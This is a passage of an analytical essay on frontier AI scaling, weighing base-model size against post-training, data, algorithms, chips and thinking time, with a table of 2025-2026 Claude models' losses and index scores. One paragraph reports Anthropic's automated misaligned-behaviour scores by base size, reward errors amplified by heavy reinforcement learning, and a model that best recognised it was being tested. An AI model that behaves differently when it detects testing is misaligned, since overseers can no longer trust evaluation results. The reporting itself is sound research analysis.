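Kaplan's statement shows that a large base model loses value quickly. Nesov estimates that pretraining improvements during 2026 were equivalent to about three times as much compute. If Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a model of the same quality would take about 10^26 after those improvements. At a threefold gain every year, a tenfold advantage in compute disappears in about two years. Kaplan's statement does not show that OpenAI was wrong to expect more from GPT-4.5, because it concerns 2026 models and methods that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5.

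A developer that takes a year to work out how to post-train a very large base model therefore loses almost half of its tenfold advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. This helps explain why OpenAI put its reinforcement learning into smaller models in 2025, even if a fully post-trained GPT-4.5 would have been excellent for a few months.

Kaplan also sees advantages in larger bases that benchmarks do not measure. Anthropic post-trained four models together and scored each for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where a lower score is better. From the smallest base to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that stronger bases generalise better from alignment training, while very heavy reinforcement learning on a smaller base amplifies any mistake in the rewards. Kaplan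 calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

This is the closest public approximation to applying the same post-training to base models of different sizes at frontier scale. It suggests that larger base models respond at least as well as smaller ones to one kind of post-training, but it measures behavior, not ability.

### Data, algorithms, chips and thinking time

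Mythos Preview came fourteen months after GPT-4.5, and much besides post-training had changed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of two changes, better data and better training recipes. They trained small models on every combination of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. Together they amount to a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year, well below Nesov's threefold estimate for 2026.

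Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why. Many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become useful only in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Where algorithms behave like this, one cannot credit a large model's success to its size or its algorithms alone, because it needed both.

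Newer chips especially favour large models, and by 2026 developers had many more rack-scale machines. If Mythos Preview is very large, part of its success is due to hardware that OpenAI lacked when it released GPT-4.5. That would support the claim that a shortage of suitable machines hurt GPT-4.5's post-training, but it would also make comparing the two models a weaker test of their training recipes.

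Longer thinking is the easiest of these changes to mistake for better training. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) attributes the faster rate largely to the extra computing that models now use per task, and adds that some recent models keep improving even when they use more computing on a task than they ever did in training. A benchmark run at maximum effort therefore rewards skills that GPT-4.5 could not show, because it answered without thinking first.

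Thinking time cannot fully explain Mythos Preview's performance. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6, also a reasoning model, on BrowseComp with about a fifth of the tokens.

### The Claude models of late 2026

Anthropic's later models show how much post-training can still improve a base model. The table combines the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.

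| Date | Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August 2026 | Internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September 2026 | Internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Autumn 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
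| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss. Anthropic's internal model from August had a clearly better base than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower, perhaps because Anthropic had not finished post-training it. If so, Anthropic's newest bases also start out underdeveloped, and the company takes weeks or months to develop their capabilities.

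The table allows a rough estimate of how much the better base contributed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss. At that rate, the next sixteen months would account for 21 of the 29.4 points Fable 5 gained, or about 70%, leaving about 8 points for the lower loss. This is close to the estimate for GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4.5. The calculation assumes that post-training kept improving at a steady pace, although the earlier period included Anthropic's first use of reasoning training.

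Fable 5.2 is the best candidate for a very large release in late 2026. It led the smaller Opus 5.5, which Anthropic post-trained alongside it, by only 2.0 points, or about two months of progress at the usual rate. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining, while Opus 5.5 probably benefited from newer pretraining methods. If so, the larger model came out slightly ahead despite its older pretraining methods.

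A clearer test may come in 2027. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects that model to be larger than Fable and to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26.
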